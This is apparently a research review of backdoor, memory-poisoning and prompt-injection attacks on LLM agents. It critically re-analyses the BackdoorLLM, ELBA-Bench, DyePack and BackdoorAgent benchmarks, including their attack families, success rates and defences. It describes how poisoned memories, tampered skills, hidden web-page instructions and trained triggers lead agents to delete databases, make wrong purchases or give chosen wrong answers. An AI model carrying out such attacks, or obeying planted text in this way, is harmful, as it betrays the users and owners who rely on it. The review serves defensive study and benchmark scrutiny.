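Memory software that rewrites or discards text also hinders these attacks. *MemPoison* reports that earlier attacks fail against software that selects what to keep. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes another attack, Zombie Agents, for needing the agent to store the same malicious text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would stop it.

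But getting a false memory stored isn't always difficult. In *Hidden in Memory*, the attack succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT and Claude, through the interfaces the public uses. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents that save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, so the behavior that makes memory useful also increases the risk.

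MemoryGraft makes the strongest assumption about the victim, which is that the agent will run code from a stranger's document. An attacker could already use that code to steal files, so poisoning the memory mainly helps them influence later sessions.

The skill attacks need no access to the victim's system before installation, and malicious skills have already turned up in public registries. SkillTrojan's trigger phrase is a bigger obstacle for the attacker, who must either be able to send the agent a request or choose a phrase that users are likely to type. AgentWorm requires the least access, but in a busy chat, other messages could distract the agent and people could notice the odd requests.

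### Clearing the store or replacing the model

*ZoneClaw* (2026) describes a good way to check where an implant is stored. The researchers attack an OpenClaw agent in one session, save its files, and start a new copy in a fresh container with those files but no conversation history. If the new copy misbehaves, the cause must be in the files.

Deleting or rebuilding those files therefore removes the implant, but none of these studies measured how well a real owner would do this. Deleting everything also loses the agent's useful memories. To keep them, the owner has to find the malicious records, and MemMorph's look like ordinary notes about past work.

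Unlike a weight backdoor, the implant survives a change of model. MemMorph prepared its records using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and they worked on all ten models tested. A new model may be more or less resistant. If the owner of an agent with the SkillTrojan skill replaced Qwen3-VL with GPT-5.2, the expected attack success rate would rise from 27% to 97%.

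## Benchmarks for backdoored language models

SkillTrojan's attack success rates (ASRs) on Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.2 are comparable because one team ran the same attack on both models and scored them the same way. Rates from separate studies are harder to compare because researchers poison different shares of the training data and allow different numbers of tries. A backdoor benchmark reduces these differences by fixing the attacks, models, tasks, triggers, scoring rules and defences, and by publishing code that runs them all the same way. Image classifier researchers already had such a benchmark in *BackdoorBench*, which covers 20 attacks and 32 defences and reports 11,492 attack-defence pairings.

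The two main benchmarks for language models mostly test a single response to a single prompt. They are still relevant to agents because agents are built on language models.

### Eight attacks in four families

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, report over 200 experiments with eight attacks, seven tasks, six model architectures and seven defences. They first posted the paper in August 2024 and revised it in May 2025. The six "architectures" are GPT-2, three sizes of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, so different sizes of one model count separately. The attacks fall into four families:

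- Data poisoning adds triggered examples to the fine-tuning data. Five of the eight attacks work this way and differ mainly in their triggers, which may be a word, a topic, a date or a combination of these.
- Weight poisoning edits the model's parameters directly. The benchmark's example, BadEdit, needs only about 15 training examples.
- Hidden-state attacks add a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs.
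- Chain-of-thought attacks put worked examples containing a false reasoning step in the prompt. BadChain is the example here, and it leaves the model unchanged.

Only data poisoning and weight poisoning produce weight backdoors. BadChain's examples would form a contextual backdoor if a harness stored and reloaded them. The hidden-state attack is a doubtful case because the added vector is itself the "trigger", so whoever runs the model has to activate the attack.

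For data poisoning, the attacker looks for the weights θ that minimize

E[ L_clean(f_θ(x_c), y_c) + λ · L_BD(f_θ(x_b), y_b) ]

where f_θ is the model and E is an average over the training examples. The first term is the model's error on ordinary requests x_c with normal responses y_c. The second is its error on triggered requests x_b with the attacker's chosen responses y_b, and λ sets how much this second error counts.

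### The same test with and without the trigger

The benchmark's main measures are the ASR with the trigger in the prompt and the ASR without it, which is a false trigger rate. Li, Huang and colleagues also report both for the unmodified model, which is essential in the jailbreaking task. Jailbreaking means getting a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. The figures for backdoored models are averages over the five data-poisoning attacks.

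| Model | Unmodified, no trigger | Unmodified, with trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 21% | 26% | 33% | 84% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 11% | 16% | 10% | 90% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 34% | 32% | 36% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 83% | 58% | 89% |

Backdoored Mistral had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89%, but the unmodified model already complied in 84% of cases. With the trigger in the prompt, the backdoor added only about 6 percentage points, which could be chance in a test with roughly 100 prompts. For LLaMA-2-13B, the backdoor added 74 points.

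The rise from 58% to 89% in the backdoored Mistral makes the backdoor look stronger than it is, because the backdoored model refused more often than the original when the trigger was absent. The training data probably explains this. In the set-up that Li, Huang and colleagues describe, half of the jailbreaking examples were harmful requests without a trigger, paired with refusals. Fine-tuning on these would have taught Mistral to refuse more often, and the trigger mostly reversed that effect. The backdoored model's behaviour does depend on the trigger, but an attacker could have got nearly the same result from the original model.

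The baselines for LLaMA-2 are imprecise. All four scores for the unmodified model are multiples of one-nineteenth, so they may come from only 19 prompts. A sample that small would make a small gap unreliable, but it hardly matters for a gap of 74 points.

Baselines also differ between tasks. When the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, an unmodified model puts about half of them in the attacker's chosen category, so an ASR of 100% is a gain of about 50 points. In the targeted-refusal task, the backdoor makes the model refuse a harmless request. Unmodified models almost never refused, while the average ASR with a trigger was between 82% and 90%, so the backdoor caused nearly all of the refusals.

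Results for the same trigger also varied by task. The date trigger had an ASR of only 5% to 13% when the goal was to change the tone of an answer, but 79% to 93% in jailbreaking. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that numbers have too little distinctive meaning for a large model to associate with a behaviour, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the date trigger worked well in jailbreaking.

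### Seven defences, one of which helped with jailbreaking

Li, Huang and colleagues tested the defences on LLaMA-2-7B, using the five data-poisoning attacks. One defence asked GPT-4 whether a prompt contained a trigger, and they found that it struggled to do so in the refusal task. The other six gave these average ASRs:

| Defence | Targeted refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
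| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantization (storing weights less precisely) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning (removing less important weights) | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing the randomness of the output | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen (replacing suspicious words during writing) | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW (making the model's layers more consistent) | 4.7% | 85.6% |

The paper's defence table gives the jailbreaking ASR without a defence as 96.1%, which makes all six defences appear to help. That figure seems to be a copying error, because it and the five results it is based on are identical to the paper's results for misclassifying film reviews, and the main table gives 84.2% for jailbreaking. Compared with 84.2%, only CleanGen clearly helped. The lower baseline also fits the paper's statement that some defences increased the ASR.

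The 42.2% ASR with CleanGen understates how well the defence worked, because the unmodified model complied with 26% of the same kind of prompts. Even removing the backdoor completely would probably leave the ASR at about 26%.

Li, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks partly to how much the responses vary. A refusal backdoor always produces much the same sentence, which a defence can learn to suppress, whereas a jailbroken model can write almost anything. They also suspect that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, which would make jailbreaking easier.

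The benchmark measures damage from the defences with perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. Pruning raised it from 7.7 to 11.9 in the refusal task. Changing the sampling temperature appeared to do no damage, but the reported perplexity was identical to the undefended model's for every attack, so it probably didn't measure the text that the defended model wrote. This defence worked best on refusals at a temperature of 3.0, and models usually run at 1.0 or below. Text written at 3.0 is likely to be garbled, which would break up the attacker's fixed sentence along with everything else. A test of clean accuracy would have been more useful.

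### Are larger models safer?

In *BackdoorLLM*, the effect of model size on vulnerability depends on the attack. BadEdit was less effective on newer and generally larger models. In one version of the film-review test, its attack success rate (ASR) was 99.5% for GPT-2, 88.6% for LLaMA-2-7B and 60.7% for LLaMA-3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was roughly 50%. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models resist weight poisoning because their parameters are more redundant. However, most of the drop came between LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, which are nearly the same size. BadEdit's developers had tested it on GPT-2, and the benchmark kept their settings, so the attack may have needed adjusting for newer models.

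By contrast, Li, Huang and colleagues found with BadChain that models that reason better are more vulnerable. Their clearest evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Problems solved without the attack | False reasoning step appears | Model gives the attacker's exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 21.2% | 82.5% | 8.6% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 34.0% | 81.1% | 15.8% |
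| LLaMA-2-70B | 50.0% | 94.7% | 38.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 51.9% | 96.4% | 44.8% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 88.5% | 99.2% | 84.4% |

The attacker's answer is the correct answer altered by a fixed rule, so a model normally has to solve the problem to produce it. The last column therefore partly measures mathematical ability. The weakest model was hardly safer, since it still added the false step more than 80% of the time. The attack was easy to notice on these problems because clean accuracy fell to 4% or less for all five models.

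Data poisoning worked about equally well at every model size tested. Three of the attacks had jailbreaking attack success rates of 81% to 86% on LLaMA-2-70B, close to the results for the 7-billion-parameter version. Reese and colleagues think the benchmark suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors, which fits the results for BadChain but not for BadEdit.

### Tests on newer models

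The models in *BackdoorLLM* came out between 2019 and 2024, and LLaMA-2-7B, the only one used to test defences, dates from 2023. Researchers still use it for comparison with earlier work, as in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Other studies use newer models. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) built a suite of six backdoor behaviours for Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. One behaviour is giving unsafe advice only to users in a certain country. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) includes Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B.

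*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *BackdoorLLM*, criticizes earlier benchmarks for using simple tasks with short, predictable outputs. Its own tasks include recommending a particular brand and writing biased peer reviews, and it adds GPT-4o to the models tested. Standard defences often left the attack success rate above 60%.

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the five data-poisoning attacks on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Without a defence, the average jailbreaking ASR was between 74% and 78%. Fine-tuning, pruning and CROW changed these averages by less than 4 points, which supports the corrected reading of the *BackdoorLLM* table. A new patch that steers the model's activations towards refusal reduced the averages to between 39% and 50%.

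A defence's ranking can also depend on which kind of poisoning a benchmark includes. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples have wrong answers. In a clean-label attack, the answers are right, and the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired answer. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested four defences against both on Llama-3.1-8B. CROW reduced the average ASR of dirty-label attacks to 15.6% but left that of clean-label attacks at about 90%. RepGuard reduced the average for clean-label attacks to 30.6% but left it at 91.7% for dirty-label ones. The data-poisoning attacks in *BackdoorLLM* are dirty-label, since they pair triggers with altered responses, so a defence like RepGuard would probably look useless on that benchmark.

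The results for CROW also conflict. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zeng and colleagues got an ASR of 12% to 17% for dirty-label attacks on a safety dataset, while Huo and colleagues got 66% to 78% for jailbreaking. The studies used different data and triggers, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

### What ELBA-Bench adds

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ELBA-Bench* that existing benchmarks concentrate on attack success rate (ASR) and neglect clean accuracy and stealth. Their benchmark covers 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 models, with more than 1,300 experiments, but it doesn't test defences.

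Seven of the attacks fine-tune a model, usually by training a small set of added weights. The other five change only the model's input, so Liu and colleagues could also run them on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. PoisonedRAG, which adds false text to a database the model retrieves from, had an attack success rate of 90% to 99% on all nine models in the question-answering tests.

ELBA-Bench also scores how much a trigger changes the meaning and perplexity of a request. It measures a false trigger rate on "false trigger samples", which are apparently inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it. This is a stricter test than the ASR without a trigger in *BackdoorLLM*, and it can expose a badly made backdoor. On a set of Twitter messages, CBA, an attack whose trigger has several parts, gave LLaMA-2-7B an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 92.5%. But the false trigger rate was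 99%, which suggests that the model responded to parts of the trigger as readily as to the whole.

Low false trigger rates are harder to interpret. The simpler BadNets attack had a false trigger rate of 10.5% on the same messages, but the model misclassified 8% of ordinary messages, so many of the apparent false triggers may have been ordinary mistakes.

The two benchmarks sometimes report very different results. For BadNets on LLaMA-2-7B with the same film review dataset, Li, Huang and colleagues report an ASR of 100%, while Liu and colleagues report 51.5%, about chance level for two categories. The two implementations of BadNets use different triggers and training settings. Results are comparable within each benchmark's set-up, but an attack's ASR can vary between set-ups.

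### One response or twenty steps

Li, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested most defences on single exchanges. An agent may call its model twenty times in one task.

Suppose a backdoored model misfires on 1% of responses without a trigger. If the misfires are independent, the chance of at least one during a twenty-step task is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

An owner would find such a backdoor much sooner than you would expect from the single-response score. But some attacks need several steps to succeed. If a data leak requires five actions and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the attack succeeds in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of tasks, assuming the steps are independent. Real steps aren't independent, because one odd action changes what the model reads next, so nobody can reliably calculate an agent's attack success rate from a single-response score.

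Benchmarks that test single responses miss triggers that an agent meets partway through a task, poisoned notes that take effect in a later session, and attacks that leave the final answer correct. *BackdoorAgent* tests the whole workflow.

### Test sets that carry triggers on purpose

Backdoors can also protect benchmarks. Test questions on the public web often end up in training data, which inflates the scores of models trained on them. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect such models. The benchmark's creator plants a backdoor in the test set, so any developer who trains on the questions also trains the backdoor into their model.

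Cheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on part of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test with ten options per question. After one round of training on the test questions, the model's score rose from 16.1% to 47.5%. They then replaced a tenth of the questions with marked ones, which contained a trigger phrase and gave a randomly chosen option as the correct answer. After one round of training on this version, the model chose the planted option for 97.5% of the marked questions, compared with 9.2% before training.

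A single trigger isn't enough evidence to accuse a developer, because a clean model may favour one option whenever it is unsure, and a random target will match that option one time in ten. DyePack therefore uses several triggers and draws a separate random target for each. For each trigger, the tester finds the model's most common answer to the questions containing it, then counts how many of these answers match the planted targets.

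A clean model has never seen the targets, so its answers can match them only by luck. With K possible answers, the probability of a match is 1/K for each trigger. With B triggers, the probability that a clean model gets at least τ matches is

P = Σᵢ₌τᴮ C(B, i) · (1/K)ⁱ · (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of B. This probability is the false-accusation rate for a tester who accuses every model with τ or more matches. With ten options, it falls quickly as the number of matches rises:

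| Triggers | Matches required | Chance of accusing a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 1% |
| 8 | 1 | 57% |
| 8 | 7 | 0.000073% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.000001% |

The bound holds whichever outputs the model favors, because the targets are chosen at random, but it applies to only one model at a time. On a leaderboard of 1,000 clean models, a tester who used two triggers and required both to match would accuse about ten models on average, while one who used eight triggers and required seven to match would almost certainly accuse none.

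Cheng and colleagues tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With eight triggers on two multiple-choice benchmarks, every model trained on the test set had at least seven matches, and no clean model had more than one. The method was less reliable on Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, where the contaminated LLaMA-2-7B matched only four of eight targets. (The paper gives the false-accusation rate for that result as 5.02%, but its formula gives 0.50%.)

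The bound limits how often a clean model is falsely accused, but not how often a contaminated one is missed. When Cheng and colleagues mixed the marked test set with about three times as many questions from another benchmark, one contaminated model matched only five of eight targets. Pretraining would dilute the marked questions far more, but the researchers lacked the computing power to test this. Judging by the reported percentages, the main MMLU-Pro experiment had only about 50 marked questions per trigger. Since Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor during pretraining, a benchmark may need several hundred marked questions per trigger to detect contamination from that stage.

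A developer who wants to cheat could also try to find and delete the marked questions, or to remove the backdoor afterwards. Cheng and colleagues reply that their method at least makes cheating harder. It can't be applied to benchmarks already released without markers.

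## BackdoorAgent, a benchmark of the whole workflow

*BackdoorAgent*, which shares two authors with *BackdoorLLM*, runs older attacks on complete agents and records each step. The preprint appeared on 8 January 2026, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published the paper in its Findings that July.

The preprint and the ACL version report the same results for the original ten text models. The ACL version adds three newer models and a test of how the share of poisoned memory affects the attacks. It omits a preprint appendix that explains how the benchmark checks each task and what the attacker wants, which matters a good deal for interpreting the scores.

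### Four agents and seven attacks

| Application | What the agent does | What counts as completing the task | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Looks up documents and answers | The answer is correct | A chosen wrong answer, fluently written |
| Code | Writes a program, runs it and revises it | The program passes its tests | A destructive operation, such as deleting a database |
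| Web | Reads pages, clicks and types | The page ends in the right state | A wrong purchase that looks right |
| Driving | Chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again | The car reaches its goal safely | An unsafe action, such as a sudden stop |

The researchers took seven published attacks and sorted them by the part of the workflow that each one affects, which they call a channel.

- Two attacks are in the planning channel. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, put a false reasoning step into some of the worked examples in a prompt, and the model repeats it when the question contains a trigger. BadAgent trains a backdoor into the model's weights.
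- The memory channel has three. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, added false texts to a database so that a model would give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*, trained a backdoor into the retriever, the component that searches the database, and left the language model alone. AgentPoison plants false records that a trigger phrase retrieves.
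- The other two are in the tool channel. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *AdvAgent*, hid instructions in parts of a web page that people don't see. *DemonAgent* (2025) describes a backdoor split into fragments that reach the agent through its tools.

To run an attack, the benchmark's software alters what the planner, the memory lookup or the tool call returns. It attaches to the interfaces between components, so it can also handle an agent that searches its memory twice in one step or not at all. It logs the context, internal state, plan, memory result and tool result at every step. If a shopping agent bought the wrong shoes, an investigator could use the log to find where the altered text entered and which later plans relied on it.

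The benchmark reports three scores. Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) have their usual meanings. Accuracy under attack is the share of triggered runs in which the agent also completes the user's task, according to the same check. The benchmark doesn't report a false trigger rate, and it measures clean accuracy on an untampered agent, so none of the scores measure how a tampered agent behaves when the trigger is absent.

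None of the scores uses the step-by-step log either. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of the five benchmarks it examined judge attacks mainly by fixed yes-or-no rules, such as whether a certain function call occurred. It calls for checking the whole trajectory instead. *BackdoorAgent* collects the data needed for this, but its main tables report only whether the attack and the task succeeded.

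### The attack matters more than the channel

BackdoorAgent concludes that an agent's vulnerability depends more on the channel than on the application, but averaging its results by attack suggests otherwise. The figures below are mean ASRs across the ten original models, five closed and five open. The BadAgent figures cover only the open models.

| Attack | Channel | Code | Questions | Driving |
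|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain | Planning | 30% | 19% | 70% |
| BadAgent | Planning | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| PoisonedRAG | Memory | 57% | 59% | 53% |
| TrojanRAG | Memory | 67% | 36% | 76% |
| AgentPoison | Memory | 70% | 47% | 65% |
| AdvAgent | Tools | 60% | 62% | 82% |
| DemonAgent | Tools | 11% | 17% | 62% |

AdvAgent and DemonAgent use the same channel, but their success rates on code differ by about 50 percentage points. DemonAgent's success rate is more than five times as high on driving as on code. The three memory attacks have more similar results, but TrojanRAG still works twice as well on driving as on question answering.

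AdvAgent, a tool attack, has the highest average across the three applications, 68%. The memory attacks average between 57% and 61%. Memory looks like the weakest channel mainly because DemonAgent lowers the average for tools.

BackdoorAgent attributes the high attack success rates on driving to compounding errors. One altered plan changes the car's position and therefore what the agent sees next, so a small disturbance can grow. This is plausible, and BadChain's success rate on driving exceeded 92% for every open model. But it was only 14% to 58% for the closed models, whose plans also affected what they saw next. A sudden stop may also be easier to cause than a destructive program, since it takes a single action. Checking the logs for whether the agents went wrong gradually or at once could settle this.

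The paper also doesn't report how often an untampered agent stops suddenly. GPT-4o mini completed only 39.5% of its driving tasks when it wasn't under attack, so some of the behaviour attributed to the attacks may be ordinary bad driving. Without the untampered agent's rate of sudden stops, readers can't do the subtraction that Shen and colleagues recommend.

Individual results are also imprecise. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but many of the driving ASRs are multiples of 1/41, which suggests about 41 triggered runs each. A rate near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 15 points.

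### How much of the memory is poisoned?

The ACL version varies the "poisoning ratio", the share of the memory or document store that the attacker controls. These are the average ASRs for the memory attacks.

| Model family | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 53% | 78% | 98% |
| Gemini | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| Qwen | 33% | 55% | 87% |
| DeepSeek | 22% | 39% | 71% |

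The middle column is identical to the paper's main results by family, so the main experiments evidently used a poisoning rate of 20%, which is very high. In the original AgentPoison experiments, poisoned records made up less than 0.3% of the store. Zou and colleagues achieved an ASR of 97% by adding five malicious texts per target question to a database of almost 2.7 million texts.

The ranking of the channels depends on this choice. At 20%, memory attacks have the highest average in four of the five families in the main results, all but DeepSeek, though they lead tool attacks on Qwen by only one point. At 10%, memory attacks would fall below tool attacks on both GPT (53% against 60%) and Qwen. Among the families in this test, which excludes Claude, memory would still rank first only for Gemini, by about a point. The comparison therefore applies to an attacker who controls a fifth of the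 store and doesn't show that memory is inherently the weakest part of an agent.

### Do better models resist?

BackdoorAgent argues that stronger models aren't reliably safer and that vulnerability depends more on the workflow than on the model. The first claim holds up fairly well. GPT-5.2, one of the models added in the ACL version, answered 89% of the questions correctly without an attack, but PoisonedRAG succeeded against it 91% of the time.

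Within a family, though, newer or larger models did slightly but consistently better. The average ASR for memory attacks was 81% on GPT-4o mini, 80% on GPT-4o, 75% on GPT-5 mini and 71% on GPT-5.2. It was 72% on Gemini 3 Flash and 66% on Gemini 3 Pro.

The second claim is harder to accept. Workflow design clearly matters, but so does the model, because models running the same workflow got very different scores. Tool attacks succeeded 60% of the time on the two original GPT models and 23% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On code, BadChain worked in 61% of runs on GPT-4o mini and 1% on Claude.

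A low ASR doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks, either. Memory attacks on code succeeded only 14% of the time with DeepSeek-R1, but even without an attack, that model completed just 25% of the coding tasks. It may often have failed at the attacker's task for the same reasons it failed at the user's.

### Where 43.58%, 77.97% and 60.28% come from

The abstract's main result is that the rate of "trigger persistence" with a GPT backbone is 43.58% for the planning channel, 77.97% for memory and 60.28% for tools. These are average attack success rates for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini on coding, question-answering and driving tasks. They don't measure how long a trigger keeps influencing an agent after it enters the workflow.

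The planning figure is the mean of six results, all from BadChain. In each pair below, the first number is for GPT-4o mini and the second for GPT-5 mini:

code (61.12 + 51.37) + questions (23.91 + 23.92) + driving (57.66 + 43.52) = 261.50

261.50 / 6 = 43.58

The researchers didn't run BadAgent, the other planning attack, on closed models, so those models' planning averages exclude it. The averages for Qwen and DeepSeek include BadAgent, whose low ASRs pull them down, so comparing planning scores between open and closed families is unfair to the closed ones.

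The memory figure averages 18 results, from three attacks on two models and three applications:

1,403.49 / 18 = 77.97

The tool figure of 60.3% combines the results of two very different attacks. AdvAgent's six results average 87.7% and DemonAgent's average 32.9%, so the combined figure is far from either attack's overall success rate.

All three figures leave out the web application, which the researchers reported separately because it needs a model that can process images. Its results varied widely by model and attack. Claude was compromised in 97% of BadChain runs but in none of the runs with the other five attacks. On Gemini 3 Flash, ASRs were 87% to 99% for every attack except AdvAgent, which had an ASR of 5%. ASRs on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-VL never exceeded 15%.

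Including the web results changes the averages considerably. GPT-4o mini was the only GPT model tested there, and its ASR under BadChain was zero, so the planning average becomes 261.50 / 7, or 37.4%. Claude's moves the other way:

without web: (1.04 + 16.53 + 13.72) / 3 = 10.43

with web: (1.04 + 16.53 + 13.72 + 97.39) / 4 = 32.17

| Model family | Planning, without web | Planning, with web | Memory, without web | Memory, with web | Tools, without web | Tools, with web |
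|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 37.4% | 78.0% | 67.6% | 60.3% | 52.2% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 32.2% | 54.8% | 41.1% | 23.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini | 38.8% | 53.8% | 71.6% | 77.0% | 49.9% | 50.0% |

The table uses averages recalculated from the individual results. For GPT and Claude, the averages that exclude the web application match the paper's. For Gemini, the paper reports 39.5%, 75.4% and 49.0%, which differ from the recalculated averages. The largest difference is nearly four percentage points, for memory.

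A single result can thus triple Claude's planning average. There is a reasonable case for keeping the web results separate, since not every model could be given the web test, but the abstract doesn't mention that it excludes one of the benchmark's four applications.

Measuring persistence would require the logs. The researchers could count the steps for which the agent's plan still reflects the alteration, or calculate the share of runs in which the agent recovers. ASR doesn't measure persistence, because an agent that obeys a malicious instruction immediately and then stops counts the same as one that carries it through ten steps.

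### Can an agent be right and compromised at once?

According to the paper, agents often keep most of their task accuracy while an attack succeeds. The best evidence is from the coding agent. Under AgentPoison, Claude carried out the attacker's operation in 86.5% of runs and completed 85.4% of the user's tasks, up from 75.8% without an attack. Under TrojanRAG, GPT-5 mini had an attack success rate of 90.7%, and its accuracy rose from 81.8% to 86.0%. The increases could be chance, but an agent can score high on both measures because a program can pass all its tests and also delete a database.

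Across the five original closed models, average accuracy fell by about 4 points on code and driving and 12 points on questions. GPT-5 mini's average on questions dropped from 78% to 54%, which an owner tracking accuracy would probably notice.

The question results raise a more basic problem. There the attacker wants a wrong answer, so a run in which the attack succeeds should count as a failure for the user. The ASR and the accuracy under attack, which the paper defines on the same runs, should then add up to no more than 100%. For Qwen3-Max under PoisonedRAG, they add up to almost 171%:

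85.96 + 84.80 = 170.76

At least 71% of the runs must therefore have been scored both as correct and as giving the attacker's wrong answer. Perhaps an attack counted as successful whenever the false answer appeared in the trajectory, even if the agent later rejected it. Or the two scores may come from different runs, despite the definition. Either way, it is unclear how many users would have received the wrong answer.

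The web scores have the same problem. Claude had an ASR of 97.4% under BadChain and an accuracy of 98.4%, although the attack aims for a wrong purchase and accuracy measures whether the final state is right. The coding application is the only one where both scores can clearly be high at the same time.

Some of the paper's examples don't match its tables. To show that accuracy under attack can equal or exceed the clean baseline, the paper cites Kimi K2 on questions, with 73.77% under AgentPoison and 71.25% without an attack. But 73.77% is the table's figure for AdvAgent. The figure for AgentPoison is 56.39%, about 15 points below the baseline. The paper's other example, Qwen2.5-72B on code, is also slightly below its baseline. The Claude and GPT-5 mini results above would have been better examples.

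BackdoorAgent also states that PoisonedRAG and TrojanRAG often exceed 90% on both open and closed models in the question and coding tasks. For the original closed models, 7 of the 20 results exceed 90%. On open models, the two attacks average 40% in those tasks, and the highest of the 45 memory attack results across all applications is 88.3%. One of the two examples given for the claim, a score of 93.9%, is from AdvAgent, which isn't a memory attack.

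### Why a token-probability detector struggled

The researchers also tried a detection signal from *CleanGen* (2024), the defence that almost eliminated the refusal backdoor in *BackdoorLLM*. A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next. CleanGen compares the suspect model's probabilities with those of a second, "clean" model, which can be less capable. If the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the clean model does, CleanGen treats the token as a sign of a backdoor and replaces it with one from the clean model.

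*BackdoorAgent* tested the signal but not the replacement. In coding, question-answering and driving tasks, tokens that served the attacker's goal had higher probabilities on average than other tokens, but the gap was small and inconsistent. A detector based on the comparison with a reference model beat random guessing by what the paper calls a modest margin.

The paper's explanation is that an agent mixes malicious steps with many ordinary ones, which dilutes the signal. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) accepts this explanation and uses it to argue for monitoring whole trajectories.

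The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. CleanGen relies on the suspect model having a backdoor that the reference model lacks, but six of the seven attacks here leave the language model unchanged. If the shop's agent reads a false note about a seller, an untampered reference model that reads the same note may also favour that seller. The two models would then agree, and CleanGen would detect nothing, however short the task is.

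A useful follow-up would be to run the detector on a model with a weight backdoor, first on single responses and then on tasks of increasing length. If detection got worse as tasks got longer, dilution would be the likely cause. If detection also worked on long tasks, the poor result in *BackdoorAgent* would mostly reflect a mismatch between the detector and the attacks. That result would then not be a reason to monitor trajectories, though doing so could still be a good idea.

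### Backdoors or susceptibility to injection?

Several of the seven attacks are not backdoors according to their designers. Xu and colleagues describe AdvAgent as adversarial prompt injection and contrast it with backdoors that an attacker plants by fine-tuning. Zou and colleagues call PoisonedRAG "knowledge corruption" and distinguish it from both prompt injection and attacks that poison training data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) also lists backdoor poisoning and indirect prompt injection separately in its taxonomy of attacks on generative AI.

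The distinction matters here because the benchmark inserts altered text while the agent is running. For planning and tool attacks, a high ASR means that an agent tends to obey malicious text once it has read it, which is susceptibility to injection. It does not measure whether an attacker could have planted the text beforehand, or whether the text would have stayed dormant until the right moment.

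Wang and colleagues trained the BadAgent backdoor into the model and got ASRs of at least 85%, but in *BackdoorAgent* its ASR never exceeded 28%. The preprint describes planning attacks, including BadAgent, as triggers embedded in the agent's planning text, and neither version of the preprint mentions fine-tuning the models. If the models weren't fine-tuned, the benchmark tested how unmodified models respond to odd text in a plan, which has little to do with a backdoor in the weights.

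AdvAgent, which Xu and colleagues designed for web agents, also performed differently in the benchmark. They reported an ASR of 97.5% on a web agent that ran on GPT-4V. In the benchmark, its ASR was between 0% and 14% on the web application but averaged 62% on question answering, which it was not designed for. Different models and websites could explain part of the gap, but the benchmark's versions of these attacks are best treated as new attacks that share the original names.

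*BackdoorAgent* still makes a reasonable case for a single framework. Earlier studies used different agents, tasks and assumptions about the attacker, so nobody could compare their results. More importantly, the harness copies altered text into the context for later steps whether it entered through a plan, a stored note or a product page. Testing all three on the same tasks can help a developer decide which interface to guard. Fernandez Arias and colleagues adopt the three channels to organize earlier research, and they agree that an agent's trigger need not be in the model's weights.

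That case supports studying the attacks together, but not calling every successful attack a backdoor. *ElasticBack* (2026), a study of tampered skills, distinguishes backdoors from other attacks by their selectivity. An ordinary injection works only within its own interaction, and many poisoned memories respond to everyday requests rather than to a specific trigger. By that standard, the attacks in *BackdoorAgent* would count as backdoors only if they remained inactive on requests without the trigger.

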